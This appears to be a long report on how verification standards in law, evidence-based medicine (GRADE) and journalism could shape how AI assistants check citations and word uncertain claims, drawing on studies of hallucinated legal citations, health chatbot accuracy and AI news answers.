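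Penalties vary with conduct and role. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026) reports that a New York federal judge ended one lawyer's case as a sanction, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

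The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first on generative AI, advises that the amount of independent review depends on the tool and the task, but that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. Florida has since amended its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

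### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

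The total cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. 2,334 bad filings would be about 2.3% of 100,000, but about 0.02% of ten million. The count of bad filings is uncertain too. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so he misses errors that nobody noticed or that an opponent got corrected quietly. He also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search.

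The trend is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. The recent figures could still rise, since a decision enters the database only after somebody has found it. A fall could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot.

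### Tests of legal research tools

Tests with a fixed set of questions can measure an error rate. The first prominent test of commercial legal products came from Stanford. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner. Both companies had promised reliable answers in their marketing. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. *Hallucination-Free?* counts an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or cites a source that does not support it, so the figures are not rates of invented cases, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes them that way.

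One result shows why an error rate needs a coverage figure beside it. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, had a hallucination rate at the low end, about 17%, but it refused or gave an answer without proper sources on more than 60% of the questions. Over 40% of the remaining answers were hallucinations. The team first released its results in 2024, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and criticises people who still cite it against current products.

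Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the newest independent comparison of research products. In July 2025, Vals AI, a benchmarking company, collected answers from three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and practising lawyers to 200 American legal research questions. The practising lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

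| Participant | Reported finding no suitable source | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alexi | 2 | 0 |
| Counsel Stack | 0 | 4 |
| Midpage | 8 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 0 |

The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT scored 80%. With 200 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The specialist products scored six points higher on average for the quality of their cited sources. All four products beat the lawyers on accuracy, sources and presentation, though Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly for writing shorter answers.

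The products rarely declined to answer, given their accuracy. None reported a lack of sources on more than 4% of the questions, and even then ChatGPT often said that it couldn't find a judgment and answered from its general knowledge. If an accuracy of 80% means that roughly one answer in five is wrong, a product that answers every question does worse than one that declines them all when an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An error in a court filing may well do that much harm.

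These results don't establish how the most widely used tools perform. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing, and Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. The answers are also well over a year old. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation tests a different task.

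AI systems can also check other people's citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search for the cases, did best. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer who relied on it would have had to check more false warnings than real ones and would still have missed about one error in six. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models struggled with the subtler errors. Newer models may do better.

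### The duty as a rule for an assistant

Applied to an assistant that drafts a court filing, the lawyer's duty becomes a series of checks on each authority.

| Check | Error it can catch | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the case in a court record or legal database | An invented case | Remove it, or mark it as not found and name the database |
| Open it and locate the passage relied on | A false quotation, or a real case that doesn't support the point | Rewrite or remove the sentence |
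| Confirm which court decided it and whether it is still good law | An overturned decision, or one from the wrong state | Say so, or mark the later history as unchecked |

Software can do most of the first check. Hicks describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million held by CourtListener, an open archive of American cases. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because no archive is complete. Schwartz told himself that *Varghese* might be unpublished. He could reasonably have kept looking for that reason, but it didn't justify citing the case.

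The second check, whether a cited case supports the claim, matters more as invented cases become rarer. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not support them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether an authority supports the exact claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. For each citation, an assistant should show the cited passage beside the sentence it is meant to support, so that the lawyer can quickly judge whether they match.

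If the assistant cannot finish checking a sentence, it should mark that sentence as unverified, however confident it is, so that the lawyer knows what to check before she signs. She cannot file the brief with the mark still in it, because Rule 11's allowance for unproved claims does not cover citations that nobody has looked up.

Not every legal answer needs these checks. Rule 11 applies to papers presented to a court, and a lawyer thinking aloud with a colleague can mention a half-remembered case. An assistant could do the same for a lawyer if it says it is working from memory, then run the checks when she asks for a draft to file. Whether the stricter standard applies would depend on what she plans to do with the text, even within the same legal research tool.

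### Whether the duty belongs to the tool

One objection to applying this duty to AI assistants is that it belongs to the lawyer. Judge Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and that existing rules make attorneys responsible for ensuring their filings are accurate. Sanctions work by deterring people, and a court can't deter a chatbot by fining it. Making the tool responsible might also do harm if lawyers stop reading the cases whose citations an assistant has "verified".

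The objection is right about liability, but the work of checking can still be shared. Castel sanctioned Schwartz, who had neither signed the reply nor had permission to practise in that court, because Rule 11 covers any lawyer "responsible for the violation". A partner who signs a brief needs her junior colleague to tell her which cases he has read. If he doesn't, she has to read them all herself or take a risk. An assistant that doesn't tell her what it has read leaves her with the same choice. The worry about complacency is a reason to show her the passage instead of a tick, particularly when automated checkers still miss errors.

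The objection also depends on there being a lawyer, but most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Rule 11 binds them too, but they often have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that a court can overturn a decision that still appears in a search. A tenant who drafts her own reply to an eviction suit with an assistant's help has no colleague to catch a false citation, so if the assistant doesn't open the case, probably nobody on her side will.

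## Grading evidence in medicine

A lawyer can usually tell whether a cited case supports her sentence by reading it, but a doctor learns less from reading a cited trial, because the trial may have reported exactly what the citation claims and still be wrong. Too few patients may have taken part, many may have dropped out, or the drug's maker may have left less favorable trials unpublished. Doctors therefore need a way to judge certainty of evidence, meaning how far they can trust a body of studies on a given question.

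### From the pyramid to GRADE

Medical schools long taught students to rank studies by design, and textbooks drew the ranking as a pyramid. Expert opinion was at the bottom, followed by reports on individual patients, observational studies (which record who gets a treatment and how they fare), and randomised trials. At the top were systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on one question. Trials ranked above observational studies because trials assign treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Outside a trial, healthier people may be more likely to take a treatment, which makes it look better than it is. Observational studies suggested for years that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease, until a large American trial found in 2002 that it did not.

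The evidence pyramid ranks kinds of study, but doctors want to know how far to trust a particular answer. A badly run trial outranks a careful observational study, and a review that pools ten bad trials outranks both. A sound trial in young men ranks just as high even when the patient is a frail woman of 85. Conversely, doctors know that insulin saves people in a diabetic coma, even though nobody would run a trial that withheld it.

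By 2000, guideline writers were also using many incompatible systems of letters and numbers, and an international group began work on a common one, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its users rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome at a time, so the same trials can give high certainty that a drug relieves pain and low certainty about whether it harms the liver. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after 20 years, the many papers explaining the method were out of date and poorly organised, and introduced a shorter version called Core GRADE.

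### The steps of a rating

Reviewers first define the question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Does exercise help back pain?" is too vague for reviewers to rate the evidence until they specify whose back pain, which exercise, what it is compared with, and how to measure the result.

The pyramid survives in the starting level. As *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains, randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating, by one level or, for a very serious problem, two:

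- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting the people who measured the results know who had received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ between studies by more than chance would explain.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** so few patients or events that the true effect could lie anywhere in a wide range.
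- **Publication bias:** signs that researchers or companies left unfavourable studies unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* treats a set of small, industry-funded studies as suspicious.

A few flawed trials need not lower the rating. Reviewers consider how much the flawed studies contribute to the pooled result and whether their findings differ from those of the sound ones.

Reviewers can also raise a rating for three reasons, which apply mainly to observational studies. The effect may be too large for hidden differences between the groups to explain easily. It may grow with the dose, or the likely biases may all work against it, so that the true effect is probably larger than the studies show. The link between smoking and lung cancer meets the first two conditions, which is why nobody needed a trial to establish that smoking causes the disease.

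The result is one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty it probably is. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends a table that gives the size of the effect and the rating for each important outcome. A fuller version adds the reasons for each rating, so readers who disagree with a rating can find the step they dispute.

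The evidence rating is only one of the things a guideline panel considers when deciding what to recommend. The panel also weighs the treatment's benefits against its harms, and considers its cost and how much patients' preferences vary. It makes a strong recommendation if it thinks almost all informed patients would choose the treatment, and a weak or "conditional" one if many would reasonably refuse. Even excellent evidence can therefore lead to a weak recommendation. For example, if a drug certainly prevents one stroke a year per thousand patients but leaves most of them tired, many people will prefer not to take it.

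### How the rating fixes the verb

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives standard sentences for expressing the ratings. A reviewer picks the row for the certainty of the evidence and the column for the size of the effect. The table shows the wording for a treatment, X, that lowers a risk.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
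|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces the risk | X reduces the risk slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces the risk | X probably reduces the risk slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce the risk | X may reduce the risk slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
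| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

"Likely" can be used instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". Only the top row contains assertions. The two middle rows contain hedges of different strengths, and the bottom row comes close to declining to answer, though it still gives the reader some information about the state of research.

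Summaries should base the size of an effect on the best estimate, even if the confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, includes zero. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, where one point is enough to matter. The confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2. The evidence is of low certainty, partly because the interval is so wide, so the right conclusion is that the treatment may increase quality of life. Many summaries would instead report "no effect", which is the same mistake as treating "not proved" as "false" in court.

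The team tested its wording in workshops and in a survey of 110 people. Of the 85 respondents outside the project who answered the question, 84 agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty. More of them objected to the words for low certainty. Some pointed out that "may" could mean "may or may not". Half found "appears" unacceptable in the example they saw, and 57% found "suggests" unacceptable. The team dropped "appears" but kept "suggests", although it had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% rejected.

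The survey asked respondents what they found acceptable, and nearly three-quarters of them were specialists in methods for reviews or guidelines. It can't show that patients understand "probably" and "may" as two different levels, a problem with any fixed vocabulary of likelihood. The verb also leaves out why the evidence is uncertain. An early version of the scheme used different words for evidence that was merely imprecise and evidence that was also biased, but the team merged the two wordings. An assistant can briefly add the reason, as in "may reduce the risk, but the trials were small".

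### From trials to a sentence

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether hip protectors, pads that absorb the shock of a fall, would help her mother, who lives in a care home. The figures are invented, except for the risk ratio of 0.84, which comes from an illustration about hip fractures by Santesso and colleagues. Reviewers find ten randomised trials with 12,000 care-home residents. Without protectors, 80 of every 1,000 residents break a hip within a year. A risk ratio of 0.84 means that protectors lower this risk by 16%, to about 67 in 1,000, which is 13 fewer fractures. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 21 fewer. The reviewers decided beforehand that a reduction of 2 per 1,000 would be worthwhile and that anything under 25 would count as small.

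| Step | What the reviewers find | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All the studies are randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Staff knew who wore the pads, and many residents dropped out | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | The trials broadly agree | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The residents resemble the mother | Moderate |
| Imprecision | Even 4 fewer fractures would be worthwhile | Moderate |
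| Publication bias | The trials were large and had public funding | Moderate |

With moderate certainty of a small effect, the assistant would say that "hip protectors probably reduce the risk of hip fracture slightly". Santesso and colleagues give the same answer in their workshop example on hip protectors. The assistant could add that this means about 13 fewer fractures a year per 1,000 residents, and that the main doubt is about how researchers ran the trials. It could not say that hip protectors prevent fractures, or that nobody knows whether they work.

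Suppose the mother lives in her own home, where the yearly risk is only 20 in 1,000. The same 16% reduction would prevent about 3 fractures per 1,000. Because the trials took place in care homes, they are only indirect evidence about her, so the rating falls to low and the assistant should say that hip protectors *may* reduce her risk slightly. A strict reviewer might lower the rating again, because the interval now runs from about 1 to 5 fewer fractures, and preventing only 1 would not be worthwhile. An assistant that repeats the care-home sentence without asking where the mother lives will overstate the evidence.

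### What a single probability hides

Suppose large, well-run trials show that drug A prevents 5 strokes a year per 1,000 patients, give or take 2, while two small, flawed trials suggest that drug B prevents 60. Under GRADE's rules, reviewers would write that drug A reduces strokes slightly and that drug B may result in a large reduction. Now suppose a calibrated assistant considers only the probability that each drug prevents any strokes at all, and puts it at 0.99 for A and 0.92 for B. If its threshold for asserting a claim is 0.9, it would say that both drugs prevent strokes. The patient would not learn that A's benefit is small, or that much of B's might disappear in a better trial.

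An assistant could convey both the size of an effect and the doubt about it with a full set of probabilities. It might put the chance that a drug prevents at least 30 strokes per 1,000 at 0.6 for B and almost zero for A. But those figures would be hard to obtain. Santesso and colleagues point out that a confidence interval takes no account of biased methods, unsuitable patients or missing studies, and that nobody can calculate how much wider those problems should make it. GRADE's levels are a rough judgement of this unmeasured uncertainty. Someone could in principle put numbers on them by checking how often low-certainty estimates held up in later, larger trials.

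Even a high-certainty statement describes an average across patients. Drug A prevents a stroke in one of every 200 patients each year, so an assistant that told a patient that the drug would prevent a stroke in her case would almost always be wrong.

### Scoring answers against doctors' criteria

GRADEpro, a program described by Santesso and colleagues, can already write an editable GRADE sentence once reviewers enter the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect. Rating the certainty is harder. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the trials behind a published review and comparing its ratings, and each reason for them, with the reviewers'. Most tests of health chatbots instead score the finished answer.

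OpenAI's HealthBench is the most elaborate of these. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model. Doctors wrote a checklist for every conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A response can earn up to ten points for meeting a criterion and loses points for harmful content. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the responses.

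One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. The conversations in this theme fall into three groups. In the first, more information would reduce the doubt, so the model should ask for it. For example, a parent might ask about a baby's fever without giving the baby's age. In the second, asking questions would not remove the doubt, so the model should hedge. In the third, there is no real doubt, so the model should not hedge. GRADE covers only part of this, because it rates published research and does not address missing facts about the patient.

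The checklists also let doctors set a different penalty for each mistake in each conversation, instead of using a single penalty for all errors. But the points are added up, so a model can lose eight points for overconfidence and regain them by being thorough. A high total is therefore weak evidence that a model words its claims with care.

Some AI systems have recently scored higher than doctors on a later version of the test. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed a system named MDIA first, at 62.7. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, the general model GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and answers written by doctors scored 43.7. These scores don't show that the systems are better than doctors at treating patients, because GPT-5.4 marked the doctors' answers and a checklist favours answers that mention more of its items.

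OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* counts "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" as part of progress in health. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, came close to the company's best models on a combined set of health tests. In September, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores of its newer GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the evaluation wrongly, so small gaps between published scores should be read with some caution. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent ranking, with a score of 58, but that index uses its own scale. A model's overall score on any of these tests could rise without the model getting better at handling uncertainty.

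### What chatbots tell the public

Tests on consumer chatbots have produced worse results. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, 2026), Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts on each topic rated the answers. Of the 250 answers, 30% were rated somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson towards a useless treatment or harm if followed without professional advice.

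Developments Today's *Medical fluency still outpaces medical reliability* reports that 32% of the chatbots' answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which usually had a single correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

Only two of the chatbots' 250 replies were refusals, both from Meta AI, and the rest rarely carried caveats. More hedging would not have fixed everything. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* reports that the researchers also criticised hedges that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. GRADE's wording rules exclude both missing caveats and false balance. Under those rules, it would be wrong to write "it works" about a remedy with no good trials, and just as wrong to write "some experts doubt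 that it works" about a popular remedy when strong evidence shows that it makes no difference.

The team designed its questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and asked them in February 2025, several generations of models ago, so the figure of one in five is not a failure rate for ordinary health questions today. The press release also seems to be wrong in reporting that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were *highly* problematic. The experts gave that rating to only 49 answers across all five chatbots, and Tiller and colleagues found only a modest excess for Grok. Developments Today gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree, which fits much better.

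Newer chatbots still make mistakes, though the rates vary. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four products on a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none, and no answer was potentially harmful. But each product gave only eleven answers, so one with a true error rate of 20% could have made no errors by chance.

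*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets and found potentially harmful content from all five products it tested. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

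### Declining on medical questions

Perhaps chatbots rarely decline to answer because nobody offers them the choice. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) offered it to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical collections, MedReason and MedQA, and showed the models one answer option at a time. In the first run, the model had to call the option true or false. In another, it could also answer "unknown". For MedReason, the team repeated the test but allowed the model to use only one source of evidence, a written chain of reasoning drawn from a checked database of medical facts.

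| Questions and evidence | Model | Accuracy if forced to answer | Coverage with "unknown" allowed | Accuracy on answered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, own knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| MedReason, own knowledge | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| MedReason, supplied evidence | GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| MedReason, supplied evidence | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
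| MedQA, own knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| MedQA, own knowledge | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% | 100.0% | 86.9% |

Since most options are false, a program that always answered "false" would be right about 75% of the time. When GPT-5.5 answered the MedReason questions from its own knowledge, it made almost five errors for each "unknown". Giving the models evidence raised accuracy far more than letting them decline did. The models' stated confidence was of some use. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, GPT-5.5 was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to support a strict threshold.

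In Ranjan and colleagues' system, the model writes out its reasoning and judges each option against it. If it marks any option "unknown", the system looks up the relevant terms in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical concepts, and the model judges all the options again. On MedReason, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 96.2% and left very few options undecided. An assistant could likewise search when it is in doubt, before it hedges or declines.

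Exam questions have known answers, so "unknown" in this test reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. A patient may also ask something that medicine hasn't settled. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) comes closer to that case with SciFact and PubMedQA, two collections in which the system must judge a claim or question against passages from research papers. A language model breaks the claim into the conditions it depends on, such as the right patients, treatment and direction of effect. A second program checks whether any sentence in the evidence supports or contradicts each condition.

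On SciFact, the system labels a claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any essential condition, and supported only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise, it labels the claim as having not enough information. The design assumes that endorsing an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a supported one, and that declining does no harm. The system can then also decline if its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Accuracy varied only modestly across six language models, but withholding the least confident answers cut the error rate substantially while the system still answered a fair share of the questions.

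However, the confidence score is flawed because it depends on the condition with the clearest evidence. A claim can score highly when one condition is well supported and nobody has studied another. On PubMedQA, one supported condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others. GRADE's reviewers would lower their rating for the missing evidence.

A larger limitation is that the program checks only whether a passage supports the claim. If the summary of a tiny, badly run trial states that a herb relieves pain, the passage fully supports "this herb relieves pain". To weaken the claim to "may relieve pain", the program would have to judge the trial as well as its summary.

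### Disagreement, urgency and poor evidence

Reviewers differ in such judgements. For the woman with hip protectors at home, one reviewer might choose low certainty and another very low, so one would write "may reduce the risk slightly" and the other "the evidence is very uncertain". Santesso and colleagues accept that certainty is a continuum and let reviewers on the border between two levels use the wording for either. A reader's letter responding to Guyatt and colleagues makes a more serious complaint, that people often misuse GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

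Neither criticism is a reason to go back to unexplained confidence. Reviewers who give reasons for a rating can find out whether they disagree about bias or about precision, which isn't possible when an assistant says only that it is "80% sure". A disagreement of one level changes the wording by only one row of the table, and nobody who followed the rules could turn low-certainty evidence into "hip protectors prevent fractures".

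Guideline panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence. GRADE discourages this but allows it in special cases, such as a threat to life. For example, doctors have few good studies of how many chewed yew seeds endanger a child, but "call a poisons centre now" still deserves to be a strong recommendation when a child has eaten yew berries, because calling is easy and a delay could be fatal. Exaggerating the danger to justify the advice would be a mistake. An assistant can say both that the risk is uncertain and that the parent should call immediately. When it quotes a guideline, it should report the certainty of the evidence as well as the strength of the recommendation, since many readers will take "strong" to mean "well proven".

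This separation suggests a different answer to whether honesty standards should change with the setting. Under the scoring rule described at the start, the assistant answered the quiz team plainly and hedged to the nurse, on the same evidence. Under GRADE's approach, both would hear "probably", and only the nurse would be told to keep the child under observation. Stakes still influence the rating somewhat, because reviewers must decide how large an effect is worth having, but they mainly affect the recommendation. The quiz team gets a slightly less useful answer, but "probably" keeps one meaning, and an assistant that doesn't know who is asking can still choose the right wording.

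Patients often need to make decisions before good evidence exists. GRADE's developers encourage panels to make a recommendation wherever they can, because people otherwise go without the guidance they came for. An assistant has the same reason not to decline to answer just because certainty is very low. For example, it can help someone with a rare disease to know that the evidence on a drug is very uncertain, that its known side effects are serious, and that a specialist would want to discuss two alternatives first.

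However, such an answer should state its uncertainty at the start. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* warns that when a chatbot is able to refuse, answering at all can make the answer seem reliable. Refusals can also be erratic. In that study, Gemini sometimes refused only one or two of three identical requests.

In other cases the missing evidence is about the patient. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The chatbots needed to ask how old the patient was, whether he had heart disease and whether the pain came on when he climbed stairs, because better trials would not have answered those questions.

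## Verification in newsrooms

Newsrooms rely on verification, the checks a journalist makes on a claim before publishing it, and on telling readers where each claim came from. Doctors rating a treatment can wait for the trials to finish, but a reporter may have to publish within the hour, while witnesses still disagree. A trial also can't settle questions such as what a minister said in a closed meeting.

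### What the guidelines require

According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the news agency's rulebook, a journalist who witnessed an event is generally the best source on it. Otherwise reporters should cross-check, ideally with two or more sources, and prefer named sources to unnamed ones. Reuters runs a story based on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only after a special authorisation procedure. The Associated Press also requires a manager's approval for anonymous material and, routinely, more than one independent source, according to its *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*. It does not allow anonymous sourcing for an official's opinion or speculation.

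A second source's confirmation counts for more when it is independent of the first. Suppose a reporter thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and an official is four times more likely to confirm it if it is true than if it is false. One official's confirmation raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Confirmation from a second official with her own knowledge raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second official is only repeating what the first one told her, the figure stays at 80%. An assistant that finds the same claim on five websites has the same problem, because all five may have copied one report.

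In 2003, a BBC reporter relied on a single anonymous source to allege that the British government had probably known that part of its case for war in Iraq was wrong. Lord Hutton's inquiry found the allegation unfounded, and the BBC's chairman and director-general resigned. The guidelines that followed said that "accuracy is more important than speed", as the law firm CMS's *New BBC Editorial Guidelines* noted. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the latest edition, in force since September 2025, puts impartiality first and accuracy second.

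Reuters journalists may not alter a quotation except to delete a redundant word or clause, and they must keep their own opinions out of news stories. The rulebook also includes instructions to try to disprove a story as well as prove it, to "Be explicit about what you don't know", and to correct errors promptly and openly.

None of these rules specifies how sure a reporter must be. A reporter who is 99% sure that a bank is about to fail still needs a second source, and a reporter who has made every check may publish despite some doubt. An editor can find out whether the reporter called the bank, but has no good way to measure how sure she was. Some researchers want assistants to produce a certificate of support before making a public claim, but newsrooms require only checks and disclosures.

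Standards also differ between media, between newspapers and even between departments of the same paper, according to Poynter's *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003). The BBC asks for "due" accuracy, meaning accuracy appropriate to the subject and to what the audience expects, so a comedy panel show has more latitude than a news bulletin. Newsrooms take extra steps when a story could damage someone's reputation. Under the *Standards of practice* at Marketplace, an American radio programme, journalists avoid reporting a threat to sue until someone files the lawsuit. They also tell the accused what they plan to report and allow time for a reply. Marketplace adds checks when the potential harm is greater, whereas the scoring rule at the start of this report would raise the assertion threshold.

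### Attribution

AP reporters must attribute, in the same sentence, any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself. This lets a reporter publish a claim without vouching for it. Suppose a minister says a cracked bridge is safe, and the reporter who recorded the interview thinks he is 60% likely to be right. Her confidence is below most thresholds for asserting that the bridge is safe, but she can be almost certain that the minister said so because she has the recording.

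Attribution matters even more for an AI assistant than for a reporter, because nearly all of its information is second-hand. Under AP's rule, an assistant would have to attribute almost every disputable fact, though it could still state without a source that Paris is the capital of France.

Attribution can also be a way to avoid answering. "The minister says the bridge is safe" doesn't tell listeners what the speaker believes, as "the bridge is probably safe" would. A parent who asks an assistant whether a berry is poisonous learns little from "one gardening site says it is harmless", and may assume that the assistant agrees with the site. Journalists are therefore supposed to help readers judge the source. The Online News Association's *Sources* asks them to make clear, as far as possible, who their sources are and what motivations they may have. Readers of a story quoting the minister,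 for example, would want to know if the minister had approved the bridge's last repairs.

### How assistants answered news questions

Journalists applied similar standards to AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

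The journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right, with a separate question about direct quotations.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited sources supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer kept the two apart.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the answer added value judgements that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
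- **Context:** whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers. In 20%, there were significant accuracy issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead the reader. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, such as altered or invented words.

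The table gives the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. The facts column excludes problems with quotations, and the quotations column covers only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
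| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini had the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. Most of its problems were with sourcing, and 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page. Its facts were often reliable, but a reader had no way of knowing which ones were. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% falls to about 34%.

The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistants to use their content where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. This request may have made the sourcing results worse. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied only by naming the broadcaster, writing "according to CBC News" above links that did not include CBC.

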